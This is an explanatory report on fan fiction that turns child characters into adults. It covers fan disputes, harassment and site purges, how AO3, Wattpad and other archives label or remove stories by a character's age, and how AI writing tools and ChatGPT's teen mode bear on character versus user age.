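# Fan fiction that makes child characters adults, and how AI writing tools treat it

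## What it means to age up a character

Fan fiction is fiction that fans write about the characters and worlds of existing books, films, series or games, usually as amateurs and without asking the copyright owner. Many of the original works centre on children or teenagers, and fans often write those characters as adults, which they call aging up. Some of the resulting stories are sexual. Fans have long argued about these stories, which also pose a practical problem for the sites that host fan fiction and the companies whose AI tools write it. They raise the question of when to believe a claim, in a story or a request, that a character from a children's series is now an adult.

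Borrowing other people's characters is an old habit. MTLR's *DMCA vs. Fair Use*, a post on a law review's blog, suggests that the *Aeneid* could pass for fan fiction of the *Odyssey*, and Dante's *Inferno* for fan fiction of the Bible. The internet gave the habit somewhere to live. FanFiction.Net, an automated archive, opened in 1998 and had more than 12 million registered users in 2023. Archive of Our Own, which everyone shortens to AO3, opened to the public in 2009. Volunteers run it, and its parent body, in Organization for Transformative Works' *About the OTW*, describes it as a noncommercial, nonprofit host for fanworks, a term that takes in art and audio as well as stories. It had 11 million registered users in June 2026, according to CNA's *Fans cheer as AO3, a popular online platform for spinoff stories*, and fans posted nearly 2.6 million works there during 2025. (A security incident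 took the site down on 29 October 2026; it came back in limited form on 15 November.)

Authors who upload stories to AO3 tag them with short labels naming the source, the characters and the kind of content. Readers search by these tags, so they can see a claim about a character's age before they start the story.

### Canon, and changing it

Canon means the source work and the facts it establishes about its characters. If an episode shows the hero's fifteenth birthday, the hero is fifteen in canon. A character who is under 18 in canon is a canonical minor.

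Owners and fans disagree about which sequels and spin-offs are canon, and owners change their minds. In 2014, for example, Lucasfilm moved decades of licensed *Star Wars* novels and comics out of the official continuity. A series that is still running also adds to its canon every season, and its characters can grow older, so a canonical minor may later become a canonical adult.

A character is aged up when their age in a fanwork is "notably older than they are (or appear) in the original media", according to *Aged Up*, an entry in Fanlore, a fan-history wiki run by AO3's parent organization. Taken literally, this includes a twelve-year-old who becomes fifteen. This report uses the term for characters who become adults, because the disputes are about them.

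An author can age up a character by letting time pass, so that the schoolchildren of canon have grown up by the time the story opens, or by changing the premise, so that the same people first meet at twenty-five in an office and were never classmates. According to Fanlore, some fans count aging up as a kind of universe alteration, and the office version clearly is one. The version in which time passes overlaps with futurefic, which Fanlore's *Futurefic* defines as fan fiction that takes place later than the canon available so far. But some futurefic, such as a story about a middle-aged detective's retirement, doesn't turn a child into an adult, and the office story isn't futurefic because it isn't set after the events of canon.

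Fans also do the reverse in de-aging stories, where an adult turns back into a child or a younger adult. Fanlore's *Featured Article Archives/2018* (2018) notes that the change can affect the body, the mind, or both, so fan writers already treat physical and mental age as separable.

### Neighbouring cases

Sometimes characters grow up in canon. Fanlore describes a television series about a superhero's youth whose lead was 15 or 16 when it began. Early on, fans set stories in the future partly so that they could write him in adult relationships. Once he became old enough to vote in the series, they no longer needed to do so for that reason. A story about him as an adult would count as aging up if written during the first season, but not if the same plot were written several years later. Similarly, an animated comedy about children of eight to ten showed them grown up in two later specials,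 so a fan who writes about those versions is following canon. A story set after the source ends doesn't necessarily follow canon, though. Many fans of one famous school series ignored the author's epilogue and invented their own adult versions of its pupils.

Canon may also leave a character's age unclear, either because the source gives no number or because its words and pictures disagree. In *Age*, children's literature scholar Vanessa Joosen (2024) points out that many illustrators draw Snow White as an adolescent, although she is seven when she flees the palace in the Brothers Grimm's 1857 text. If canon really does leave the age open, a writer who makes the character twenty doesn't contradict it. But this is probably less common than canon simply not giving a number, since other details can show that a character is a child, such as being in the third year of primary school.

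Fantasy has many characters who outlive human limits, including some who are three hundred years old but look nine. Their high age comes from canon, so a fan who repeats it hasn't aged them up. Joosen's chapter describes how scholars of age distinguish numerical age, the count of years, from other-perceived age, which is the age other people attribute to someone, and from functional age, which compares a person's health and abilities with those of others. These roughly agree in most human characters but not in an ancient childlike spirit, so readers learn little from the spirit's numerical age about whether the story presents an adult.

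The practice hardest to distinguish from aging up is changing only the character's stated age. The author writes "twenty" where the source had "ten" but keeps the same classroom, guardians and way of talking. This is not aging up under the definition above, because the author still writes the character as a child. Both kinds of story can carry the same tag, so the tag can't show whether a character has been aged up.

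### Why authors do it

The first motive Fanlore lists is plausibility. A writer who wants a character to hold a job, rent a flat or run a household needs that character to be older. In the fandom of a popular series about a high school for superheroes, most aged-up works take place after graduation, when the former pupils are working professionals. Fans of comic-book teenage hero teams also age up the sidekicks and put them in charge.

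Parenthood is another common subject. Fanlore's sample description of a futurefic has two men walking their three-year-old daughter to school. Fanlore's *Next Generation* classes stories about the children of canon characters as a branch of futurefic. The parents in these stories must have grown up, even if they are only minor characters.

Other reasons come from writing alongside somebody else's plot. If a series is unfinished, the next episode may contradict a story set the following week, while a story set fifteen years later is less likely to be contradicted. Some sources cover only a day or two, which leaves no room for extra events. Others take place during a war, and a writer who wants to show two characters talking over breakfast may find it simplest to set the story after the war ends. When a prequel shows the boyhood of someone whose adult career the audience already knows, fans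 like to continue the story up to that career.

Some authors just want to know what the child would be like at thirty, which Fanlore lists as a separate reason for aging up a character.

Sex appears on Fanlore's list of motives in two forms. Some authors age characters up because they want to write an adult relationship and will not write one about a minor. Critics suspect that other authors use the new age as a pretext, and fans quarrel over this. Fanlore is a fan-written wiki and doesn't count the stories under each motive, so it can't show how common any of them is. It does show that readers can't tell from the term "aged up" alone whether a story has sexual content. According to the wiki, fans of one animated series sometimes age up the two young leads, but usually not for explicit work.

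### Stated age and portrayed age

A character's stated age is the age given in a story, tag or request. The portrayed age is the age that the story as a whole conveys, regardless of the stated age.

Suppose a story introduces its hero as twenty-six, but in the next chapter he waits for the school bus, his teacher sends home a note about his spelling, and his mother turns off his light at half past seven. His stated age is twenty-six, but his portrayed age is about eight. Any reader would notice the mismatch, and most would conclude that the number was a mistake or a joke.

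Researchers assign ages to hundreds of fictional characters in much the same way. In *Constructing Age in Children's Literature*, Haverals and Joosen (2021) and a team of annotators studied 32 books by the Dutch author Guus Kuijer. They recorded a character's age where the text gave it or allowed them to work it out. Otherwise they relied on context, counting a character at primary school as a child, a parent as an adult and a grandparent as old. They then used software to compare how the younger and older characters speak. The two groups quarrel about equally, but the children use more intensifiers, flatter denials and more colourful insults when they do. Annotators on a related project at Antwerp marked up 242 books, and Constructing Age For Young Readers' *Age-associated traits* lets anyone look up the adjectives, possessions and verbs associated with characters of different ages.

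So readers can judge a character's portrayed age from evidence in the text, using rules they agree on, rather than by taste alone. Haverals and Joosen acknowledge that the rules are rough. Some people have children before they are 20, and classifying every parent as an adult reinforces the assumptions the study set out to question. One author's dialogue is also a narrow basis for claims about how children in fiction talk.

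Readers make the same kind of mistake. Joosen reports an interview study in which an eleven-year-old boy was puzzled by a grown man in a novel whose mother still packs his lunch, because the boy thought older people could make their own food. The man is still an adult, as are grown-ups who are very short, need daily care, or spend the weekend on video games. A reader who relied on any one of these cues would mistake many real adults for children.

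A character can also look older than he is. The hero of Frank Cottrell-Boyce's novel *Cosmic* (2008), which Joosen discusses, is twelve, but he is so tall and has so much facial hair that strangers take him for a man. He passes for a substitute teacher and gets to test-drive a car. The reader always knows he is a child, because the reader has access to his thoughts and knows his father. The comedy depends on the difference between his other-perceived age, which is adult, and the portrayed age of the book as a whole, which stays at twelve.

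AO3's volunteers consider both explicit statements of age and contextual clues when they check a work's labels, according to AO3's *Spotlight on Policy & Abuse* (2025).

### AI writing tools, and whose age is in question

Fans can now use two kinds of AI tool to help write these stories. General assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are chatbots that write fiction among many other tasks. Story and roleplay services are built for interactive fiction or for conversation with invented characters. The two differ more in purpose than in ability, since a general assistant can also play a character. Both have more difficulty judging a character's portrayed age than an archive does, because an archive's volunteers can read the whole of a finished story. An AI tool has to respond to a request, which may contain little evidence beyond the stated age, or to a conversation that is still going on.

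The user's own age also matters for both kinds of tool, and news coverage of "age" and chatbots is often about this. *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rolling out a stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026 and will try to enrol all young users automatically. An Arabic-language article in Asharq Al-Awsat, *كيف يتنبأ «ChatGPT» بعمر المستخدم ويُفعّل تجربة المراهقين؟*, explains how the company estimates a user's age. The system looks at the general topics a user discusses, the hours at which the account is active, patterns of use over time and the age of the account, and it can overrule the birth date given at registration. ChatGPT is then more cautious with teenagers about graphic violence, dangerous challenges and some kinds of role-play. OpenAI concedes that the system makes mistakes. Where the option is available,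 an adult misjudged as a teenager can have the restrictions removed by sending a live picture of their face or an identity document to an outside firm.

None of that bears on how old a character is. If a fifteen-year-old asks for a story about a sixty-year-old surgeon, any reason for care comes from who will read it. If a forty-five-year-old asks for a story about a ten-year-old's first day at a new school, the character is still a child. Proof of the user's age is not evidence of the character's age. Age checks protect young users from material meant for adults, while rules about characters govern what the tool will write for anyone.

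## Why fans disagree about sexual stories with aged-up characters

Critics who call aging up a pretext argue that an author who writes sexual stories about the adult character is expressing a sexual interest in the child. They reason that the audience knows and likes the character as a child, and that the adult in the story is still that character. According to Fanlore, this belief caused a great deal of conflict in the late 2010s and early 2020s. The wiki leans towards the defenders, and its page on aging up treats the critics mostly as a problem to explain, so the fan comments it quotes are a better guide to the objection than its own summary.

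### Does the child grow up?

The audience usually met the character as a child. Defenders reply that many authors were children at the time too. Someone who read a school series at eleven and writes about its pupils at twenty-six first knew them as something like classmates, and has grown up alongside them. That reply doesn't apply to an author who was forty when the series began. Critics also find some support in real life, since many people would be uneasy about a man who courts a woman he used to babysit, even if she is now thirty. Part of that unease is about his old authority over her, and a reader has no such authority over an invented person. The rest is about how he saw her when she was small, and critics have the same worry about how authors see the characters.

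The weak point in the critics' argument is the claim that the adult is "still that character", which can mean either that the adult is the same person as the child or that the adult still has the child's qualities. As defenders point out, people grow up. A woman of thirty is the same person as the girl in her primary school photograph, but her husband's desire for her is not evidence of how he sees the girl in the photograph. For the critics' argument to work, the adult must still have the child's qualities as well as the same name and past.

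Unlike the real woman in the marriage, an invented character has grown up only as far as the story shows. Fan fiction writers seldom describe a familiar character from scratch, because readers already remember the face and voice from canon, and in these cases they remember a child's. A writer who wants readers to picture an adult therefore has more to do than a novelist introducing a new character.

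### Can a reader tell why the author wrote it?

Fanlore quotes two versions of the argument that these stories reveal their writers' motives. One fan, trying to explain the critics' thinking, supposes that nobody would think of such a story unless they had already seen the child sexually while watching the show. Another accuses writers of changing the age as cover, and says they would write about the child at the canon age if they could avoid the backlash.

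The first version overlooks other reasons for writing such a story. An author may want to show two former schoolmates married and dealing with adult problems, and may include sex because stories about couples often do. The second version is flawed because no evidence could count against it. An author who would never write a sexual story about a minor will raise the characters' ages, and so will an author who only fears getting caught. If raising the ages is treated as evidence of guilt, the scrupulous author has no way to appear innocent.

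Defenders conclude that nobody can tell an author's motive from a text. Aburime (2021) adds in *The cult structure of the American anti* that adults write the teenage love stories on television, and audiences don't generally assume the scriptwriters are paedophiles. This is a good reply to an accusation against a particular author, but it doesn't show that the accusation is false. Some authors may well fit the critics' description, and readers can't tell which ones from the text.

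The critics' general claim, that aging up is mainly a route to sexual stories, should be easier to check. AO3 authors can rate their works, and "Explicit" is the highest rating. Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of these ratings for works tagged as aged up. Across the whole archive, about 18% of works were rated Explicit and 16% Mature, the next rating down, according to an old set of figures from AO3. *An Archive of Pining Stats* uses a public release of AO3 data that includes the ratings and tags of 7,269,693 works up to February 2021. A fan who can program could probably use that data to work out what share of aged-up works are rated Explicit.

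If few stories with aged-up characters were explicit, that would weaken the claim that sex is the usual reason for aging characters up. Finding that many were explicit would prove less than critics might hope, because some of them would come from writers who refuse to write sexual stories about minors and so make the characters adults first.

### Stories that change only the number

Critics' stronger answer is that "people grow up" doesn't defend a story that changes only a character's stated age, because the story is still about a child. Readers can check this objection against the text without knowing the author's desires or whether the author grew up with the series.

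Some defenders come close to accepting it. One fan quoted by Fanlore argues that it takes an enormous leap of logic to find paedophilia in a story that deals with adulthood in ways unrelated to sex. That argument applies to a story about careers, rent and ageing parents, but it is much weaker for one in which sex is the only adult thing about the character.

Many critics go further and reject sexual stories about aged-up characters, however adult the character has become. Aburime reports that antis, the fans most opposed to such material, believe these stories still sexualize someone underage. Taken strictly, this view means that a pupil introduced at twelve could never count as an adult, even after the series itself had shown the character's fortieth birthday. Few people would accept that about canon, and it's hard to see why a convincingly adult character should still count as a child because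 a fan wrote the later chapters.

The writer Stitch, who has criticized both camps, says aging up is one of the things that fans rigidly label as harm even though they are "far harder to label". Stitch made the remark in *What is an anti?* (TWC Editor, 2022), a roundtable in *Transformative Works and Cultures*, an academic journal published by AO3's parent organization.

### Antis and proshippers

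The names "anti" and "proshipper" both come from "shipping", which means wanting two characters to be in a relationship. Fanlore's *Anti ship* dates the current sense of "anti" to about 2016, when older fans began using it for people who harassed others over pairings they considered immoral. Some fans now call themselves antis. Proshippers, or anti-antis, oppose them. The two sides also argue about incest, abuse and large age gaps between adults, so you can't always infer a fan's position on aging up from the label.

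Fans fought over pairings long before this, but mostly about which was more convincing or more likely to happen. *Między interpretacją a moralnością* (Ciesielska and Rutkowska, 2021) places anti-shippers between that older argument about interpretation and a newer one about morality. The best-known case comes from *Voltron: Legendary Defender*, an animated series about the pilots of a giant robot, which ran from 2016 to 2018. Supporters of one pairing accused supporters of a rival pairing of endorsing paedophilia. *Finding a Dead Dove in the Refrigerator* (Urbańczyk, 2022) points out that the rival pairing was two adult men a few years apart in age. This helps explain why some fans now dismiss the accusation immediately, even when the characters are children in canon.

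Antis also have reasons that don't depend on a rivalry. They think fiction shapes what people accept in real life, and they worry most about minors, abuse survivors and people from disadvantaged groups. Urbańczyk notes that many source works are for young audiences, who may find disturbing stories while looking for their favourite characters. Fanlore's *Minors in Fandom* records that sexualizing canonical minors makes some young fans uncomfortable. A fifteen-year-old who identifies with a fifteen-year-old hero would understandably dislike finding that adults write sexual stories about him, whatever age they give him. *Anti-Fan Archive* reports that some antis also argue that material which provokes such disgust does direct harm simply by existing.

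Proshippers differ in their views, but *Anti-Fan Archive* describes a shared belief that how people treat others matters more than what fiction they write or read. They accept that anyone may find a story disgusting, but don't think disgust justifies harassing its author. Many add that fans aren't responsible for every child who goes online, and that tags let readers avoid what upsets them. (Tags offered less protection before 2018 because readers without an AO3 account could search for a warning but couldn't exclude it.) Some want fan fiction to have the same freedom as published novels, and others value it as a way for survivors to write about what happened to them.

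The more moderate proshippers Urbańczyk describes accept that fiction can influence attitudes, and they care whether a story presents abuse as romantic or as abuse. In *Fandom's lighthouse in a sea of censorship*, written for the free-speech group FIRE, Macy also concedes that the worries behind calls for restriction "aren't entirely baseless". The moderates and the antis disagree more about what to do about fiction's influence than about whether it exists.

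Age divides the camps more clearly than politics or identity. Aburime cites a 2017 survey of *Voltron* fans in which 581 people, or 29% of respondents, identified as anti, which implies about 2,000 respondents in all. Of the antis, 92% were under twenty-four and 61% were under eighteen. Despite its size, the survey is poor evidence about fans in general, because its respondents answered an online form and came from the fandom where the quarrel was fiercest. Stitch thinks most fans belong to neither camp, which is plausible but only an impression.

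Scholars have mostly studied how the two sides talk. In *Fans Like Us*, Bradburn (2023) coded 400 Twitter posts by antis and proshippers from ten fandoms. Bradburn found that antis treat a fan's choice of pairing as a sign of the fan's morals, while older fans had treated it as a matter of taste. Victor Larsen's thesis, summarized in Fanlore's *It Makes Me, a Minor, Uncomfortable*, analysed 500 Tumblr posts from 2015 to 2020. Larsen concluded that antis used violent language, jokes and false accusations to win support for their preferred pairing.

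Posts like these show how the arguments work but not how many fans object to aging up, since people who post about a quarrel aren't typical of those who read without posting. The research also tends to be critical of antis. Urbańczyk observes that most of it concerns the damage antis do, and that scholars who know fandom's history with censorship rarely welcome antis' demands. Aburime's essay, which compares antis to a cult, is an extreme example.

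### Harassment

Urbańczyk describes people who published proshippers' home addresses, flooded their inboxes with death threats and images of gore, and told them to kill themselves. When the researcher Renee Ann Drouin set up a survey to collect victims' accounts, she became a target too. Some antis sent proshippers and AO3 volunteers the kind of material they wanted to remove from the internet, which suggests that they mainly wanted to drive people out. Most antis reject such methods, according to the same 2017 survey.

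People who engage with a work can also face accusations. In *Writing To Cope*, Rosenberg recounts how Twitter users rebuked the television producer Bryan Fuller for engaging with explicit fan art, partly because they believed the artist belonged to a group that supported paedophilia. Fuller replied that cruelty disgusted him, but art did not. Fanlore reports that disputes over aged-up characters have led some authors and artists to stop participating publicly in fandom.

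Proshippers harass people too. In the TWC Editor roundtable, Stitch, who writes mainly about racism in fandom, describes strangers contacting employers to demand Stitch's dismissal, and one who claimed to have filed a police report. These strangers said they were protecting fandom from antis. In an essay on Stitch's Media Mix, Stitch criticizes anti-antis who take any call to think critically about media as an attack. Alexis Lothian, a gender studies professor on the same panel, says that sweeping claims that a kind of story is always harmful provoke equally sweeping replies, which can end up dismissing the question of harm altogether.

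Nobody has good figures on which side harasses people more. Stitch believes that harassment by antis looks more common partly because fans don't talk about harassment by the other side.

### The purges

Older fans have seen sites delete stories in bulk, which gives them another reason to resist calls for bans. Before the web, in 1981, Lucasfilm told the publishers of *Star Wars* fan magazines that they could carry on if they left out pornography, as Macy recounts. Online, FanFiction.Net removed stories en masse in 2002 and again in 2012, according to Urbańczyk. The site still prohibits explicit stories, according to toastystats, in *[Fandom stats] How do ratings compare on AO3 vs. FFN?*, although it has a rating for mature ones.

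The most important episode in this dispute came in 2007, when LiveJournal, a blogging site that much of fandom then used, suspended about five hundred journals after a campaign by a group called Warriors for Innocence. The suspended journals included fan fiction communities and groups where survivors discussed childhood sexual abuse. The site's owner, the American firm Six Apart, apologized and restored much of the material over the following months. Urbańczyk blames a Russian company for the suspensions, but that company did not buy LiveJournal until later in 2007.

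Tumblr banned adult content in December 2018, although some accounts date the ban to November. OTW (2018), AO3's parent organization, was answering fans' questions about the announcement by 8 December. It said that the ban seemed to target images more than text, and that Tumblr's filters were already flagging innocent posts. It also traced AO3's founding to the policy change at LiveJournal.

These purges show that a site acting quickly against a whole category can remove survivors' groups along with the stories it was targeting. None of the purges was specifically about aging up, and they don't show that a careful reader would misjudge any particular story. Defenders who remember them tend to hear a complaint about one story as the start of another purge. Most antis are too young to remember the purges and joined fandom after AO3 was created.

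## How fan fiction archives label and judge a character's age

AO3's founders responded to the purges by building a site that labels disturbing stories instead of removing them. According to AO3's *Terms of Service FAQ*, commercial sites often welcomed fanworks while they were building an audience, then banned some kinds to suit the owner's taste or the advertisers. The FAQ also argues that people tend to see a romance between two women as more sexual than the same romance between a woman and a man, so they report it more often and sites remove it more often. Rules against racist speech have also been used against members of minorities who were describing racism. AO3 thinks no large site has solved this problem, and tries to reduce the risk by making no moral judgements about fiction.

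The FAQ gives no figures for this, but it acknowledges as a drawback that AO3 hosts works containing bigotry and other objectionable material. AO3's *Content Policy* sets a goal of "maximum inclusiveness of fanwork content" and rules out removing anything merely for being offensive. Many readers don't know about this policy or don't accept it. More than 15% of the complaints AO3 receives each year are about content that offends someone but breaks no rule, according to AO3's *Spotlight on Policy & Abuse* (2025) on offensive content.

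### Ratings, warnings and tags

Anyone posting a story on AO3 has to select a rating, which is about how intense the content is, and Archive warnings, which are about whether certain kinds of content appear. A story can be rated Explicit for a long and bloody battle, so a reader can't tell from the rating alone whether it contains sex.

AO3's ratings are General Audiences, Teen and Up Audiences, Mature, Explicit, and Not Rated, which is the default. The only boundary AO3 enforces between them is that a story with graphic adult content can't be rated General Audiences or Teen and Up Audiences. Stories with the other three ratings show a notice that readers must click through, unless they have an account and have turned it off. Authors have the final say on whether a story is rated Mature or Explicit.

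Archive warnings have no default. Authors must choose at least one of six options before they can post:

- Graphic Depictions of Violence
- Major Character Death
- Rape/Non-Con
- Underage Sex
- Creator Chose Not To Use Archive Warnings
- No Archive Warnings Apply

The top four are the specific warnings. "Creator Chose Not To Use Archive Warnings" is an opt-out that tells readers the story may contain any of the four. Authors use it to avoid spoiling a plot twist, or because they aren't sure whether a scene needs one of the warnings. AO3 always accepts it as sufficient. On its own, "No Archive Warnings Apply" means that the story contains none of the four beyond a brief reference.

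AO3 kept its list of warnings short because it wanted only those that many users had asked for and that a small team of volunteers could enforce consistently.

AO3's "Underage Sex" warning covers depictions of sexual activity involving humans under 18 in Earth years, regardless of the law where the author lives or the customs of the story's world. AO3 acknowledges that countries disagree about the right age and says 18 seemed likely to help the most users. The warning doesn't cover kissing or events that happen offstage. For elves, robots and vampires who stopped growing centuries ago, AO3 lets the author decide whether to use the warning. Its absence from a story about an ancient, childlike spirit therefore doesn't show that AO3 considers the spirit an adult.

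Until November 2024 the warning was "Underage", which a newcomer might have taken to cover any story with a child in it. AO3 (2024) announced the longer name as part of a rewrite of its terms, and said that neither the meaning nor the enforcement would change. The site relabelled existing works automatically, and authors who disliked the new wording could switch to the opt-out. The full rewrite received several thousand comments in two weeks, mostly favourable by AO3's account. The board of AO3's parent organization approved it on 19 November 2024, and AO3's *Terms of Service* (2026) still carried that date at the end of July 2026.

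Authors can also add free-form labels such as "Aged up", which AO3 calls Additional tags. These tags are voluntary, and AO3's volunteers don't correct inaccurate ones. An Additional tag can't replace a required warning. If a story needs the Underage Sex warning, its author must select that warning or the opt-out, even if an Additional tag mentions the character's age. Otherwise, readers who filter out the warning could still come across the story.

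A reader who wants to avoid sexual stories about minors needs to exclude both "Underage Sex" and the opt-out. Those exclusions won't hide stories about aged-up characters, which need neither label if the characters really are adults in the story. Critics of aging up can filter out those stories only by voluntary tags, so they depend on authors to use them. AO3 doesn't save exclusions, so these critics also have to set the filter again for every new search or bookmark a page of filtered results.

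### The presumption of adulthood

AO3's *Spotlight on Policy & Abuse* (2025) on ratings and warnings explains how the volunteer committee that enforces the site's terms judges a character's age. If nothing indicates that a character is under 18 in the fanwork, the committee presumes that the character is 18 or older, even if the character is a minor in canon. It considers stated ages as well as context, such as a clear sign that the story is set in a period when the character is underage.

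The FAQ applies the same rule to stories that are set outside the canon timeline and give no ages. If the ages are ambiguous, AO3 assumes the author has aged the characters up.

A girl might be fourteen in the third book of a series. If a fan story about her opens on the night before that book's school chess final, the date is enough to make her fourteen, even though the story gives no age. If she owns a bakery and is late with her taxes in another story, AO3 would treat her as an adult even if the author never mentions a birthday. A third story might show her on a train, arguing with a friend about a chess opening, with no hint of the year, a school or a job. Many readers would picture the girl they remember, since the scene gives them no other image of her, but AO3 would presume that she is an adult.

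The committee's volunteers also go by the fanwork rather than canon when they decide whether a dead character was a major one, which suggests that their approach to age is not special leniency towards aging up. A character with a single line in the source can be a major character in a fanwork about their funeral.

Neither the FAQ nor the committee's post gives a reason for presuming adulthood instead of using the canon age. Workload is a plausible reason. The archive has more than 16.7 million works from over 76,000 fandoms, according to FIRE. Volunteers who started from canon would have to look up the ages of unfamiliar characters and decide which canon to use when a film and a comic gave different ages.

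The rule is least clear where a stated age and the context conflict. AO3 lets authors state a character's age in the tags, the notes or the story itself, but an author's note might give the age as twenty while every chapter takes place in the third year of secondary school. AO3 lists both explicit statements and contextual clues as evidence without ranking them. It defers to the author in borderline cases and insists on a label in clear ones, which suggests that a stated age doesn't settle the matter, though AO3 hasn't published how much contextual evidence would outweigh it. The committee also keeps its cases confidential and won't rule on a work in public, so outsiders can't infer the standard from past decisions.

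### From complaint to label

AO3 doesn't check stories before they appear, and its volunteers look only at reported works. A reader who thinks a story marked "No Archive Warnings Apply" should carry the Underage Sex warning can report it through a form linked at the bottom of every page. The form requires an email address but not an account. AO3 says the reader should name the character and identify where the relevant scene is and where the story indicates the character's age. The sample report in the committee's post quotes a line about a recent birthday party.

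A volunteer then has to confirm the problem independently. If a report about an 80,000-word story is vague, the committee will probably ask for details, and it closes the case if none arrive. The process can take several months. Sending the same complaint many times only slows it down, and AO3 may treat repeated baseless complaints as harassment, so the form is a poor way for either side in disputes over shipping to attack the other.

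If the committee finds nothing wrong, it doesn't tell the author about the complaint. If it agrees with the reader, it emails the author, who can add the specific warning or the opt-out. If the author does neither, the committee adds the opt-out. AO3 says it never deletes a work for lacking a warning, although its policy allows administrators to hide a work whose labels are inadequate. It rarely penalizes authors over labels, and usually only when they undo a correction, keep mislabelling their stories after the committee has contacted them, or mislabel to harass somebody.

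Both the author and the person who complained can appeal by replying to the committee's email. At least one administrator who took no part in the original decision reviews the appeal, and nobody outside the committee can overrule the result.

When the committee has to act for the author, it labels the story "Creator Chose Not To Use Archive Warnings", even though the creator didn't make that choice. Readers can't tell from this label that a character is a minor, because authors also use it for other reasons, such as hiding the victim's name in a murder mystery. AO3's volunteers may have concluded that the character is fifteen, but they don't publish that conclusion.

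### Stricter rules for pictures

AO3 bans sexually explicit photographs and photorealistic images of real children, and says it will expel anyone who shares them and report that person to the authorities. It also bans photorealistic images of any person from stories with underage sexual content. This second ban includes AI-generated images, and it applies even if the image is not sexual and the person in it is clearly an adult. AO3 allows drawings and cartoons if the work has the right rating and warning.

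AO3 concedes that not every such picture records real abuse or comes from illegal material. It chose a blanket rule so that volunteers could apply it uniformly, without subjective judgement. The same volunteers do have to judge characters' ages in written works.

AO3 also requires clearer evidence of a character's age to impose an Archive warning than to ban a sexually explicit photorealistic image. The committee can insist on a warning only if the story clearly calls for one, so doubt about the character's age favours the author. But the FAQ bans such images from any work whose tags, notes or text indicate that the characters *may* be under 18.

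### Why an AI tool can't simply copy the presumption

The presumption of adulthood affects only how a story is labeled. AO3 keeps the story whether its volunteers decide that the hero is fifteen or twenty-five. If they wrongly presume that he is an adult, some readers will come across a story they had tried to filter out. That is a real drawback for those readers, but the committee can correct the label later if somebody sends better evidence.

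If an AI tool's rules forbid sexual content about minors, the character's age determines whether it should write the story at all. A tool that wrongly treated a minor as an adult would produce what its rules forbid, and labeling the story afterward wouldn't undo that. AO3 can also avoid deciding doubtful cases because its opt-out tells readers to proceed at their own risk, but the tool has no equivalent. These differences don't show how strict a tool should be, but a company that wanted to adopt AO3's presumption would need its own argument for it.

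### Sites that remove stories

Other story sites are a closer comparison, because they do use content rules to decide which stories stay up. FanFiction.Net's rules mostly don't depend on a character's age. In 2002, according to Fanlore, the site purged stories rated NC-17, the American film rating for adults only. Its ban on explicit stories covers characters of every age, so making a character older doesn't make such a story acceptable.

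Wattpad, which hosts both original and fan fiction, announced in *Upgrading our moderation capabilities* (2024) that from 15 April 2024 it would prohibit depictions of sexual acts involving anyone under 18 and remove stories that broke the rule. Teenage characters may still kiss and hold hands, and a story may allude to a sexual relationship between them without describing it. The company addressed the change to writers of teen and young adult fiction. Most of them invent their own characters, who have no canon age to conflict with the story.

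The announcement doesn't mention aged-up characters. "Anyone under 18" most naturally means anyone under 18 in the story, which would allow a character who is a schoolboy in canon to appear as a thirty-year-old. But Wattpad didn't say whether moderators should consider his age in canon, or what they should do if the story says he is thirty but portrays him as a child.

Wattpad's size also makes careful reading difficult. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) gives an average of about 75.7 million monthly users worldwide between February and December 2025. The company uses automated tools as well as human moderators, who can leave a reported story alone, mark it as mature or remove it. Users can appeal a decision within six months, and people review the appeals.

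Wattpad introduced new moderation tools shortly before the age rule, and authors soon complained of sudden removals. Fanlore's *Wattpad Purge 2024* collects their reports of removed work, including stories that had been on the site for ten years and a book by a member of Wattpad's programme for writers. The authors could see no pattern in the removals. The reports come from people who lost work, and they don't show how many removals were mistakes. Some date from early April, before the age rule took effect, so that rule can't explain all of the removals.

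PaperDemon, a small site for art and writing, bans explicit sexual depictions of anyone under 18 in both. It has published a more detailed test for judging age, but only for pictures. Moderators look for signs of physical maturity in a drawing or comic and presume that a figure who shows them is at least 18. Artists don't have to state an age, but if they state one under 18, the site removes the work however grown-up the figure looks. Moderators would need other evidence to judge a character's age in prose, since there is no figure to inspect.

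The Petulant Poetess, a moderated archive for Harry Potter fan fiction and original work, has the clearest wording on aged-up characters. Its *Submission Rules* forbid graphic sexual acts involving characters under 16, which they give as the age of consent in both Britain and the United States, though it is higher in many American states. They tell authors to follow the canon timeline and add, "We cannot just accept that in your mind a character's age is different." The rules have probably not been revised for years, since they still send authors to a Yahoo group, a service that closed in 2020.

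This archive starts by assuming that characters are their canon age, whereas AO3 starts by assuming that they are adults. It can do so because almost all its fan fiction shares one canon, whose dates its administrators presumably know, and because they read new authors' submissions before posting them. A story set fifteen years after the pupils leave school should be accepted because it follows the canon timeline, but one that changes only a pupil's stated age should be rejected. The rule is harder to apply to stories set in alternate universes, which the archive also accepts. Read strictly, it would exclude a story that makes the pupils thirty-year-old office colleagues during the years when canon has them at school, however convincing they are as adults.

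## When a stated adult age is not believable

Whether moderators start from canon or presume adulthood, they still have to read the story, and readers infer much that authors never write down. Philosophers have argued about how readers do this since the 1970s, usually using Sherlock Holmes as the test case. Their theories explain fairly well why readers accept most stated ages but not others, although they weren't developed with fan fiction based on children's series in mind.

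### How readers fill in a story

*Truth in Fiction* (1978), by David Lewis, explains why "Holmes lived in Baker Street" sounds true and "Holmes was a short-order cook in Paris" sounds false, even though no detective called Holmes ever lived in Baker Street. Lewis treated such sentences as short for longer ones that begin "In the Holmes stories". To test one, he considered possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have been, in which someone tells the story as known fact. The sentence is true in the story if some such world where it holds differs less from our own world than any such world where it doesn't. Holmes has a liver, although Conan Doyle never mentions it, because a detective without one would be a needless departure from reality. Inspector Lestrade's blood type is undetermined, since nothing in the stories favours one answer.

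Lewis also offered a version that uses the world as the story's original community believed it to be, rather than the real world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) explains why he wanted it. In one of Holmes's cases a snake climbs down a bell-rope, which the species Conan Doyle probably had in mind supposedly can't do. Holmes plainly solves the case in the story, but judged by the zoology he got it wrong. Using what Conan Doyle's readers believed avoids that result.

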